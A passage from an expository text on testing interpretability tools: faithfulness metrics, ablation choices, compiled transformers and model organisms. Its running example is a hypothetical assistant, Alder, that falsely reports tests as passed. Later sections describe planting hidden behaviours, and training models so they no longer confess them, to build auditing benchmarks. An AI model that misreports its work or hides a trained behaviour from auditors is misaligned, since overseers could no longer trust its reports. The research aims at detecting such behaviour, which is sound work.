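A percentage of the full model's score can flatter a circuit, since a model with every component ablated may still score above zero. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore subtract that baseline:

F = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the measure of performance, such as the gap between the two names' scores, and "nothing" is the model with every component ablated. F is 0 if the circuit does no better than nothing and 1 if it does as well as the whole model. F can also fall outside this range. It is above 1 when the circuit outperforms the model, usually because the circuit leaves out components that suppress the behaviour.

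Suppose that Alder's developer proposes a circuit for how Alder chooses between "passed" and "failed" when it reports on a test log. The measure m is the average lead of the right word over the wrong one. The developer runs the test with two kinds of ablation:

| Ablation | Whole model | Circuit | Nothing | F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 5.0 | 4.2 | 1.0 | (4.2 − 1.0) / (5.0 − 1.0) = 0.80 |
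| Zero | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0 | (2.0 − 0) / (5.0 − 0) = 0.40 |

Researchers searching for circuits generally aim for an F of at least 0.8, according to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026). So the same circuit passes with mean ablation and fails badly with zero ablation, even though both tests were run correctly.

Suppose some components outside the circuit detect that the next word has to be a verdict. Mean ablation preserves this information because it is the same for every prompt in the set, while zero ablation destroys it. The average activations also make "passed" more likely, because most of the logs are of successful tests, and this is why "nothing" scores 1.0 in the first row. Whether the circuit is good depends on whether detecting that a verdict comes next counts as part of the behaviour. The developer has to decide that before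 running the test and report the decision.

### How far the choice of test moves the score

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) revealed this problem in real circuits. It compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. It then varied the test while keeping the 26-head circuit fixed. Scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%, compared with the 87% reported in the original study.

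Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Ablating heads at every position in the sentence, instead of only at positions the circuit doesn't use, also lowered the scores. Ablating individual connections between heads, instead of whole heads, raised them. One version that ablated connections at specific positions had a median score well over 100%, even though it best matches the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it.

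The result also depended on whether the scores were averaged before or after they were converted to percentages. If the full model scores 4.0 and 0.5 on two sentences and the circuit scores 3.0 and 1.0, averaging first gives 2.0 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. The percentage can be enormous for a sentence on which the full model barely prefers the right name, and Miller and colleagues found some in the tens of thousands.

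The circuit also matched the model better on average than on single sentences. In some versions of the test, scores for the middle half of the sentences spanned as much as 50 percentage points. An average can hide this spread when overshoots on some prompts cancel shortfalls on others. Someone who wants to know why Alder gave a particular false report needs the circuit to be accurate for that report.

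More recent benchmarks deal with the problem by fixing the procedure. Mueller and colleagues supply the altered prompt for each original and always score with resample ablation. They also measure F at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, so that nobody can pick a flattering size. If k is the share of connections in the circuit, they report

CPR = ∫ F(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − F(k)| dk

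with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The first, the circuit performance ratio, rewards methods that find the components which help with the task. The second, the circuit-model distance, is best at 0 and rewards methods that reproduce the model's behaviour, including its weaknesses. The *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition in finding circuits, uses the same two measures. On the task with the two names, random circuits in GPT-2 small had a distance of 0.75, and the best search methods got down to 0.02 or 0.03.

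A fixed procedure makes scores comparable, but the chosen ablation may still be the wrong one. One search method in the benchmark had a distance of 0.03 when it used resample ablation to find circuits and 0.29 when it used mean ablation. Mueller and colleagues expected such a gap because the benchmark also uses resample ablation to score circuits. Part of a good score therefore comes from using the same ablation for the search and the test.

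The toolkit by Seth and colleagues instead reports six diagnostics together, because changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of search methods. Reporting several results is probably more useful for a single circuit in a single model. If Alder's developer had published only the 0.80, readers could not have known about the 0.40.

### Parts that are missing and parts that do nothing

A circuit can have a high F without containing everything the model uses. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and gets the right answer if either works. Each circuit alone would have an F of 1, even though an explanation that mentioned only one would omit the other.

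They propose two further criteria. A circuit C is complete if it continues to behave like the whole model M when both lose the same parts. For every set K of components in the circuit,

|m(C without K) − m(M without K)|

should be small. In the example, let K be the whole of the first circuit. The explanation is then empty and scores nothing, while the model carries on with its second circuit, so the difference is large and exposes the gap.

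A circuit is minimal if each of its components matters. For every component v there has to be some set K such that

|m(C without K and v) − m(C without K)|

is large. The set K is necessary because of redundancy. If the explanation includes both of the identical circuits, removing a part of one changes nothing until the other has gone.

This kind of redundancy exists in real models. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers in GPT-2 small, the score dropped by only 5%, because other heads that normally do little of this work took over. They suspect the cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but did not test this.

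Such compensation is a serious objection to simple ablation tests. If Alder's developer ablates a component and the false reports continue, that component may still be what normally produces them. Checking completeness could address this, but a full check takes a lot of computation. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only try a sample. Random subsets and whole groups of heads produced small differences. But a search that added heads to K one at a time, each time choosing the head that made the difference largest, found sets with differences of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original score. The circuit did better on minimality, although some heads contributed only about 1%.

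They also tried a simpler circuit without the backup heads and without two heads that work against the right answer. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the larger circuit's differed by 0.46. But it was much easier to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete, so choosing by faithfulness alone would have favored the worse explanation.

### Causal scrubbing

Ablating everything outside a circuit tests where a behaviour comes from. It leaves the circuit unchanged, so it can't test claims about what each part of the circuit computes.

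Wang and colleagues separately tested one part of their explanation, that certain heads pass on the position of the repeated name's first occurrence. When they replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences with a different position signal, the score fell at least 88% as much as when they altered the heads that receive the signal. When they changed the name but kept the position, it fell less than 8% as much. This is good evidence that the heads' effect depends on the position and hardly at all on the name.

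Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, extends this idea to a whole explanation. The researcher writes down which facts about the prompt each component's output depends on. They then replace each component's activation with its activation on a randomly chosen prompt that shares those facts. For the heads above, any sentence with the repeated name in the same position would do. Components the explanation leaves out receive activations from arbitrary prompts. The researcher works backwards from the output to the input, making a separate random choice for each path through the model.

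If the explanation is right, these swaps should not lower the score. If the heads also passed on the name and the model used it, the swaps would scramble the name and the score would fall, revealing an error that ordinary ablation would miss.

The computation required grows very quickly with the depth of the model. In GPT-2 small, a path can go through any one of 12 heads or skip them all at each of the 12 layers, which gives 13¹² (about 23 trillion) possibilities before counting MLPs and positions in the sentence. Miller and colleagues say the approach is often intractable in practice, and they left it out of their experiments. Passing the test is also informative only to the extent that the explanation simplifies the model. The explanation "every component depends on every detail of the prompt" always passes, because the only permitted swap is with the same prompt.

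A version that takes less work tests a single variable. One hypothesis in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark is that language models add two-digit numbers by carrying the one, as people do. Adding 17 + 25 needs a carry, but 30 + 47 doesn't. If researchers have found where the model stores the carry, copying the value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. In Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, one of the strongest methods for finding such variables produced the predicted answer in 65% of cases at its best layer. Either the method found only part of the variable or the model doesn't add in quite this way.

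### States the model never enters

Every ablation puts the model into an artificial state, so the result may be weak evidence of how the model normally works. This is most obvious with zero ablation, but replacing a component's output with its average has the same problem. If a component outputs +1 for "passed" and −1 for "failed" about equally often, its mean is about 0, a value it may never output on a real log.

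Resample ablation avoids this because each component takes only values that it would really produce, and Mueller and colleagues follow earlier researchers in preferring it for that reason. But the components can still take a combination of values that never occurs, such as when half the heads are processing a sentence about Mary and the other half one about Gary. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, warn that altered prompts can push activations away from their normal range and make components look important when they aren't.

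An edit can also cause the opposite error by activating a pathway that is dormant in normal use, leading the researcher to credit the model with a mechanism it doesn't ordinarily rely on. Critics raised this problem about one popular method in 2023. Its defenders replied, among other things, that explanations found with the method still let people predict and control the model. That is a fair answer if the developer wants to change Alder's behaviour, but it is much less helpful for learning what Alder does without edits, which is usually the question before a release.

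### Sufficient on the tested prompts

Suppose a circuit for Alder's reports gets an F of 0.95 with all three kinds of ablation. The developer has then shown that the circuit is causally sufficient on the tested prompts, meaning that it produces nearly all of the measured behaviour when the rest of the model is ablated in those ways. This is a stronger kind of evidence than a probe's accuracy, which shows only a correlation. But Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, caution that ablating a circuit shows the effect of the chosen ablation on the chosen prompts, and does not yet show that the behaviour has a unique location.

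The restriction to tested prompts matters because a circuit found on one set of prompts may not work on similar ones. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four simple tasks, for example by changing the sentence structure or the number of people mentioned. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants of the same task. Of 136 pairs across three models, only 43 transferred in both directions, while 86 transferred in one direction and 7 in neither.

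In one task, a prompt lists which object is in which box and asks about one of the boxes. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found on questions about the first object had an F of 0.93 on those questions, but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. The model seems to use at least partly different components for the two sets of questions, even though a person would call them the same task.

Widening the set of prompts improves coverage but can combine separate mechanisms into one explanation. Rai and colleagues mixed the box questions with simple additions and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1 8B. It had an F of 0.92 on the additions and 0.70 on the boxes, as good as or better than the circuits found on each task separately. Those separate circuits failed on each other's tasks, with scores of 0.12 and −0.17. All but 2% of the connections in the mixed circuit came from one or both of them.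 The search had put two mechanisms together, and the faithfulness score did not reveal this.

Their remedy is to group prompts by which connections matter for each one and find a circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test. For Alder, this could separate honest reports on short logs from reports on logs too long for it to read, if the two have different causes.

### Several explanations can pass

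More than one explanation may fit even when the prompts cover every possible input. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether explanations are identifiable, a term from statistics that here means the accepted tests single out one explanation.

They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR. This function takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if they differ. There are several ways to build it from simpler logical steps:

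(a or b) and not (a and b)

(a and not b) or (b and not a)

The network was small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. For each circuit, they found an average of about 536 consistent ways to read its neurons as logical steps, or 45,543 in total. They also started with two candidate algorithms, searched the network for places where swapping values had exactly the effect the algorithm predicted, and found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

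Some of the 85 circuits presumably differ only by a harmless extra connection, and a minimality rule would discard those. But Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per layer to 910,000 in networks with five, and no network had exactly one.

These networks are small, and a language model may have less room for alternative explanations because it has to use its components for many jobs at once. Training the small networks on several functions together gave this idea some support, since it reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. But the researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They leave open whether the problem persists in large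 language models, and argue that anyone who thinks it disappears should show why.

Another reply is that uniqueness isn't always necessary. A developer who only wants to suppress false reports can use any circuit that lets them do so. But uniqueness matters when the developer uses the explanation to predict what Alder will do on untested prompts. Two explanations that agree on every tested prompt can disagree on new ones, and a high F for one is no reason to prefer it to the other.

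### The dispute over group operations

Researchers ran into this problem with networks that learn to combine permutations. A permutation is a way of rearranging a set of objects, and five objects have 120 of them. Carrying out one permutation and then another has the same effect as a single permutation, so the results form a 120 × 120 table. The network sees part of the table and has to fill in the rest. A later study of the same task, *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), trains on 40% of the entries, which leaves 8,640 for testing. The test entries are new combinations of permutations the network has already seen, so it has to learn the rule for combining them.

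Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that such networks multiply matrices. Mathematicians can assign each permutation a a matrix ρ(a) in such a way that ρ(a)ρ(b) is the matrix for the combined permutation ab. According to this account, the network looks up the two matrices, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer c the score

trace of ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹)

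where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and c⁻¹ undoes c. This is largest when c is the right answer. The researchers offered ablations as confirmation. Removing the main directions that carried the product matrix raised the network's loss, a measure of its error, from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. Removing the parts they had labelled as noise did no harm and often helped.

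*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used the same set-up and came to a different conclusion. In its account, the network sorts permutations into families called cosets, such as all permutations that put a given object in a given place. Each neuron adds one number for the first permutation and one for the second. The numbers cancel if the combined permutation belongs to a particular family, so when the neuron is active, the network can rule that family out. By doing this across the 25 combinations of object and place, it can work out the whole permutation.

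They also ran ablations. Removing the neurons that didn't follow the coset pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 networks. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where the matrices are single numbers, and argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted cosets equally well. Their best test was of a prediction that would be surprising if the networks multiplied matrices. If only a value's distance from zero matters, then replacing the neurons' usual activation function, which discards negative values, with the absolute value, which makes them positive, should improve the network. When they made this change, the loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

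Both papers had passed peer review at the same major conference, a year apart. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then found that each had described real properties of individual neurons, but neither had explained how the neurons work together. Both had missed that the matrices shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves (five evenly spaced ones in the main example) and that the neurons are built from these vectors. This structure explains why a neuron looks like part of a matrix and why it takes the same value across a coset.

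Wu and colleagues also repeated the coset interventions on a network where they knew the coset account could not hold, and the results went in the same direction. They conclude that interventions like these can provide strong evidence against an explanation but weaker evidence for it.

As a stricter test, Wu and colleagues turned each explanation into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a given network without trying every input. A good explanation should make this possible because it allows shortcuts. For the 100 networks they trained, the coset explanation never produced a guarantee above 0%. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and took about a third of the time needed to check every input, but it guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks. Lan and colleagues cite this study as having reconciled the two accounts, but Wu and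 colleagues claim only a step towards that and say they understand about half of the networks. They also warn against reading too much into a failed guarantee, because someone has to translate the explanation into a program by hand, and a clumsy translation can fail even when the explanation is partly right.

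## Compiled transformers with a known mechanism

A compiled transformer has a known mechanism because a researcher writes a program and uses a compiler to turn it into the transformer's weights, rather than training the network. The researcher can then run an interpretability tool on the transformer and compare the result with the program. The researchers who disagreed about the permutation networks had no known mechanism to check against.

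### From a program to weights

The usual compiler is *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023), which takes programs written in RASP, a small language whose instructions match what the parts of a transformer can do. It turns elementwise instructions, which compute something at each position separately, such as whether the token is "x", into MLPs. It turns select-aggregate instructions, which move information between positions, into attention heads. For each position, "select" specifies which positions to take information from, and "aggregate" averages a value over them.

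This program gives, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that equal "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line writes 1 wherever the token is "x" and 0 elsewhere. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages is_x over the selected positions. For the input x a c x, the values are:

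| Position | Token | is_x | Values averaged | frac_prevs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | a | 0 | 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | c | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | x | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 |

Tracr represents the program as a graph and works out every value each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and input length are finite. It then replaces each instruction with a ready-made block, arranges the blocks in layers, reserves separate entries of the residual stream for each variable, and fills in the weight matrices without any training.

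For this program, the residual stream has 14 entries. Twelve describe the input, and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. The model has two layers, which do the following:

- The attention part of layer 1 does nothing. It is there only because every layer has to start with attention.
- The MLP of layer 1 looks up each token and writes is_x, which is 1, 0, 0, 1.
- The attention head of layer 2 averages is_x over the positions so far and writes 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.
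- The MLP of layer 2 does nothing, and the model outputs frac_prevs.

The head can compute an average because attention weights add up to 1. Each weight is proportional to e raised to a score, and Tracr gives selected positions a score of 100 and unselected ones a score of 0. Therefore, at position 3, the first three tokens get a weight of 1/3 each, and the fourth gets a weight of almost 0.

So the correct circuit consists of the layer-1 MLP, the layer-2 head and four connections. The embedding supplies the token at each position to the MLP and the position numbers to the head. The MLP passes is_x to the head, and the head passes the fraction to the output.

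Lindner and colleagues suggest using such models to test probes as well. A probe trained to detect "x" would reach 100% accuracy on the embeddings, before the layer-1 MLP has computed anything, because the embeddings already encode the token's identity. Someone who assumed that the model computes is_x at the first layer where the probe succeeds would be wrong, and checking the program would reveal the error.

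### Scoring a tool against the right circuit

Information can flow between six parts of the model: the embedding, two attention heads, two MLPs and the output. Each part can send information to every later one, which makes 15 possible connections, or edges. Four of these belong to the circuit (true edges) and the other 11 do not (false edges).

A discovery tool usually gives each edge a score, and its user keeps the edges above some threshold. Suppose a tool ranks the edges so that the true ones come 1st, 2nd, 4th and 6th. Lowering the threshold has this effect:

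| Edges kept | True edges found | False edges kept | Share of true edges | Share of false edges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 15 | 4 | 11 | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve plots the share of true edges found against the share of false edges kept, at every threshold. The area under it (AUROC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen true edge outranks a randomly chosen false one. Here the tool puts three of the 4 × 11 = 44 such pairs in the wrong order, so its AUROC is 41/44, or about 0.93. Guessing would score about 0.5. A perfect score of 1 means that every true edge outranks every false one, so some threshold gives exactly the right circuit. The user still has to find that threshold, and on a model like Alder the true edges aren't known.

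A high AUROC can also hide a bad circuit when true edges are rare. Suppose a network has 1,000 edges, 57 of them true, and a tool keeps 90% of the true edges and 5% of the false ones. It returns about 51 true edges and 47 false ones, so nearly half of its circuit is wrong. True edges were about this rare in the small models in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026), where the median true circuit contained 5.7% of the edges. The paper's method had a median AUROC of 0.946. But when it could keep no more edges than the true circuit has, a median of only 53% of the edges it kept were correct, and it found 46% of the true ones.

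Even in a compiled model, the correct circuit depends on the kind of ablation. Miller and colleagues found that the fraction program has different correct circuits under zero and resample ablation, and that search methods recovered the correct circuit perfectly only when they used the matching kind of ablation. For example, the edge from the embedding to the layer-2 head carries only position numbers, which are the same for every prompt. Resample ablation replaces them with identical numbers, so the output doesn't change. Zero ablation erases them, so the head can no longer average over the right positions.

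### Perfect scores on compiled models

Several methods have achieved perfect results on Tracr models. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, which works backwards from the output and removes each edge whose ablation makes little difference. With zero ablation, it recovered the exact circuits for the fraction program (10 edges at the neuron level) and for a program that reverses lists (15 edges). *Circuit Compositions* (2024) reports that its method found every neuron in the circuits of four string-editing programs, with 100% faithfulness.

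*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (O'Neill and Bui, 2024) shows how easy such a test can be. Its method had a perfect AUROC of 1 on four Tracr programs, including the fraction program. The method compares how attention heads behave on prompts where the model can do a task and on similar prompts where it can't. It trains a small SAE on the heads' outputs, counts how many of the SAE's codes each head uses only when the task is possible, and puts the heads with many such codes in the circuit.

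A compiled model runs its program on every input, however, so O'Neill and Bui had no prompts on which the circuit was off. They created the contrast by editing activations. They added random noise to the activations of heads whose weights were all zero and set the activations of all other heads to zero. In a Tracr model, whether a head's weights are all zero largely determines whether it belongs to the circuit. O'Neill and Bui therefore partly used the correct answer to create the data from which the method had to recover it. They say that good performance was to be expected on such a simple task.

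On three tasks in ordinary trained models, the same method scored between 0.82 and 0.95 at finding the right heads. Those figures are harder to interpret because earlier researchers identified the reference circuits by hand, so some of the method's apparent mistakes could be mistakes in the reference.

The main objection to Tracr models, which applies even without edited activations, is that a tool can succeed on them for reasons that don't carry over to the models people use. For example, a "tool" that lists every component with a non-zero weight would correctly name the layer-1 MLP and the layer-2 head on the fraction program, but it would name every component of a model trained in the ordinary way. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most weights and activations in Tracr models are zero, and that none of their features share directions in the residual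 stream, whereas features in trained models are thought to.

Lindner and colleagues accept this and call such tests "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". They also tried to make their models more realistic by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream. For the fraction program, this reduced 14 entries to 6 with essentially no loss of accuracy. A compressed sorting model also got nearly every answer right, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original. The original gives each possible target position its own entry, while the compressed model seems to use a single number. The compression therefore made the model more realistic but also made the original program a less accurate description of how the model works.

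### Training a network to follow the program

To get both realistic weights and a reliable answer key, Gupta and colleagues train a new network by ordinary gradient descent while forcing it to follow the compiled model part by part. Each component of the compiled circuit has a counterpart in the same layer of the new network. The new network has up to four heads per layer, while Tracr models usually have one or two, so some of its heads have no role in the circuit.

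The training relies on interchange interventions, which are resample ablations under another name. Take x a c x as the base prompt, which the network processes, and c a a x as the source of the replacement activation. On the source, is_x is 0, 0, 0, 1. If the compiled model's layer-1 MLP writes those values while the model processes the base, the layer-2 head averages them and the output becomes 0, 0, 0, 1/4. Training then penalises the new network for three kinds of error:

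- Behaviour: without any swap, it should output 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.
- Interchange: with the same swap in its own layer-1 MLP, it should output 0, 0, 0, 1/4, as the compiled model does.
- Strictness: with a swap in a component outside the circuit, it should still output 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

An earlier method used only the first two. Gupta and colleagues found that networks trained that way often let components outside the intended circuit influence the output, so the answer key was wrong. The strictness penalty fixed most of this. The team trained its 16 main models until both kinds of swap gave the right output every time on validation data. In a further test, no single swap outside the circuit changed the output more than 9% of the time for the fraction program, or more than 4% for the others.

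The weights also look much more natural. For the fraction program, Gupta and colleagues compared each model's weight distribution with that of a normally trained network, using a measure that is 0 when two distributions are identical. The new network scored 0.16 and the Tracr model 6.87. The circuits in most of the new networks were also harder to recover with ACDC than those in the Tracr versions, as one would expect if Tracr models make the job too easy.

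They then compared ACDC with four faster methods. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each edge, and EAP-IG averages several gradients for a better estimate. Subnetwork probing learns which parts of the model to keep while preserving its behaviour, with one version selecting components and the other selecting edges. ACDC clearly beat the version that selects components (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier comparisons, mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had found the two roughly equal. ACDC did not differ significantly from EAP-IG, and plain EAP did badly. This is useful evidence that testing on more realistic models with known circuits can reveal differences between methods that other tests couldn't.

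The known circuits may still be imperfect. Training swapped only one component outside the circuit at a time. When Gupta and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with averages at once, the fraction model never came within 0.05 of the right answer. It was within 0.25 for 84% of outputs, a wide margin for a number between 0 and 1. Models that choose between categories did better, with accuracies from 63% to 100%. Zero ablation of single components also showed that some outside the circuit had large effects. Gupta and colleagues concede that this may mean their circuits are not entirely true, but note that zero ablation is widely considered unreliable.

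So a tool that uses a different kind of ablation could lose points for reporting an edge that matters. A later version of the training swaps a random half of the components outside the circuit at the same time, which discourages the network from keeping backups like those in GPT-2 small. The benchmark, InterpBench, has since grown to 86 models.

### The 2026 extension

Tan and colleagues needed more examples because they were training a neural network to recognise circuits in models it had never seen. They took 30 candidate programs from an existing collection, compiled them with Tracr, and trained new networks with Gupta and colleagues' method. Then they reloaded each network and checked whether it reproduced its program's behaviour on new inputs. Of the 30, 21 failed this check and one did not compile within the time limit, so they kept the other 8.

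The existing models are also less varied than their number suggests. Tan and colleagues considered 84 InterpBench models but dropped 48 because their circuits duplicated those of 8 others, and one more because the released model was defective. Programs that double, square or cube each number probably account for many of the duplicates, since each needs only a lookup table in an MLP. Passing on 50 such models is therefore little more evidence for a tool than passing on one.

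The low yield suggests that writing more programs won't automatically produce more usable test models, even at this tiny scale. The largest network in Tan and colleagues' test set had 1,520 edges, and each network runs a single program. The yield does not prove that the approach fails on harder programs, because more tuning might have fixed some of the 21 failures. Gupta and colleagues had adjusted the weight of the strictness penalty between 0.4 and 10 to suit each program. The networks that trained successfully may also be unrepresentative, if the programs that are easiest to train into a network have circuits that are easiest to find.

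The extension is still valuable because it allows a direct check on faithfulness scores. Tan and colleagues compared each method's circuit-model distance, one of MIB's two faithfulness measures, with its average precision in finding the true edges. Average precision is 1 when a method ranks all the true edges above the false ones, and low when many false edges rank near the top.

| Method | Circuit-model distance (lower is better) | Average precision (higher is better) |
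| --- | --- | --- |
| Subnetwork probing on edges | 0.047 | 0.51 |
| EAP-IG | 0.054 | 0.62 |
| EAP | 0.168 | 0.49 |

Subnetwork probing reproduced the models' behaviour far better than EAP did, but was hardly better at finding the circuit. EAP-IG was slightly worse than subnetwork probing at reproducing behaviour, but clearly better at finding the circuit. This supports the worry that a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour without being the one the model was built to use.

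Rankings by AUROC are not very stable either. When Tan and colleagues drew the ROC curves from every available threshold instead of ten fixed circuit sizes, ACDC moved to first place, with a median of 0.979, and another method fell from 0.950 to 0.887. Small differences between tools on this benchmark therefore mean little unless they persist when the scoring changes.

### What a pass and a failure are worth

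Suppose Alder's developer wants to use a circuit-finding tool to explain the false test reports, and first tries it on compiled models. Failure there would be strong evidence against the tool, because these networks are tiny and perform one task each. A tool that can't recover a mechanism in them is unlikely to recover one in a language model with billions of weights. Gupta and colleagues make the same argument for InterpBench.

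There are exceptions, because a tool can fail on an artificial model only because the model is artificial. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because the networks had been trained to perfection, and suggested that this could explain why EAP did badly. EAP-IG did well on the same networks, which makes the explanation more plausible. Lindner and colleagues point out that some methods might depend on properties that real models have and compiled ones lack. Someone who defends a failed tool this way should be able to name the missing property and show that the tool works when that property is present.

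Success is much weaker evidence, since many tools that are useless on large models could pass as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of the tools that would work on Alder pass the test, and so do 70% of those that wouldn't. If the developer starts out thinking that the tool is as likely to work as not, then

probability that it works after a pass = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70) = 58%

probability that it works after a failure = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.30) = 14%

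Passing InterpBench is stronger evidence for a tool than passing on plain Tracr models, because fewer bad tools should pass. It would still justify little more than trying the tool on a larger model.

Some tools can barely be tested on compiled transformers. Gupta and colleagues did not evaluate SAEs because their networks have too few features for the results to mean much. A natural language autoencoder starts from copies of the model under study and has to write English, which a network that only counts the letter "x" cannot do. Lindner and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever compile a full language model. To test these tools on one, researchers have to train a behaviour into it, so they will know what the model does but not how it does it.

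## Models trained to have a known hidden behaviour

A model organism is a model that researchers have trained to have a known behaviour or objective. Alder's developer could make one by training an honest assistant to report that tests passed when it never ran them, and could then check whether an interpretability tool reveals the change. Researchers ran similar experiments on image classifiers in 2022 and 2023. They planted trojans, hidden triggers such as a small patch that makes the classifier give a chosen wrong answer, and tested whether interpretability tools could help people find the triggers.

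Researchers who train a model organism know its training data and can measure how often the behaviour appears, but they don't know the mechanism behind it. Their answer key is a sentence such as "this model prefers Italian food", rather than the list of connections available for a compiled transformer. They can use the model to test whether a tool identifies the right behaviour, but not whether it explains the behaviour correctly.

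The researchers' description of the hidden behaviour may be incomplete, because training can change more than they intend. Some of the models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) learned to give risky financial advice and became misaligned in other conversations too. If the description mentioned only finance, a grader relying on it would mark a tool wrong for correctly reporting the wider misalignment.

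### How researchers plant a behaviour

There are four common sources of training data. For Alder's fault they would look like this:

| Method | Training data |
| --- | --- |
| Demonstrations | Conversations in which the assistant reports passing tests it never ran |
| Synthetic documents | Invented articles stating that this assistant reports passing tests it never ran |
| Preference pairs | Two answers to each request, with the false report marked as the better one |
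| Distillation | Answers written by another model that already gives false reports |

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used both demonstrations and synthetic documents to build *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 model organisms for auditing games. For each of 14 behaviours, they trained some models on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones to keep the models otherwise normal. They trained others on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which evaluators observed the behaviour in an assistant called PRISM-4. These models behave as the documents describe when told in a prompt that they are PRISM-4. Anthropic also began with synthetic documents when it built its 2025 hidden-objective model.

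The usual method for preference pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO). For each pair, it minimises

loss = −log σ(β [r(chosen) − r(rejected)])

where r(y) is the logarithm of how much more probable answer y has become since training began, and β is a fixed number. If the two answers to a question about cakes differ only in the oven temperature, most of what they have in common should cancel out, and training acts mainly on the temperature. Training on demonstrations has no such contrast. It makes everything in the example more likely, including its style.

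In distillation, a "student" model learns from the answers of a "teacher" model that has the behaviour. Researchers may choose a student built on a different base model from the teacher's, because a closely related student can pick up the teacher's preferences even from data that seem unrelated to them, such as lists of numbers.

Organisms made in these ways often admit to the behaviour when asked, which would make an audit too easy. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore trained them further. They generated prompts that got the models to confess, had another language model rewrite the answers to remove the confession, and trained some models on the rewritten answers alone. Other models were also given the original confessions as examples of what not to write, and these were less likely to confess. Models that had learned from synthetic documents still confessed more readily than those that had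 learned from demonstrations.

### Traces of narrow training

Most organisms come from narrow fine-tuning, an extra round of training on data about one thing. Minder and colleagues found that this leaves a trace in the activations even when the model is processing text about something else. They ran each organism and its original model on 10,000 passages of text unrelated to the training, and calculated the average difference at a middle layer for each of the first five tokens:

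δ(j) = average of (organism's activation at token j − original's activation at token j)

They read δ with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts δ into a prompt and records the token the model predicts next. They also steered the organism with δ. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the top token was "Culinary". When steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model trained on risky financial advice wrote "Triple the risk to make returns?"

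The researchers gave these results to a language model acting as investigator, which could also send five prompts to the organism and the original model. It identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of 33 organisms, compared with 39% when it had 50 prompts but no results. This criterion was fairly lenient, since naming the topic was enough for the organisms with false facts. A score of at least 4 out of 5 required more specific details, and the investigator achieved this for 30% of organisms when it had the results and 1% without them.

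Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its loss by favouring cake-related text in every context. To test this, they replaced the component of the organism's activation along δ with the original model's value. Predictions on the training documents got worse in all three models tested, and predictions on ordinary text got better in two of them. In the third, replacing activations along almost any direction did some harm, so the result on ordinary text was inconclusive.

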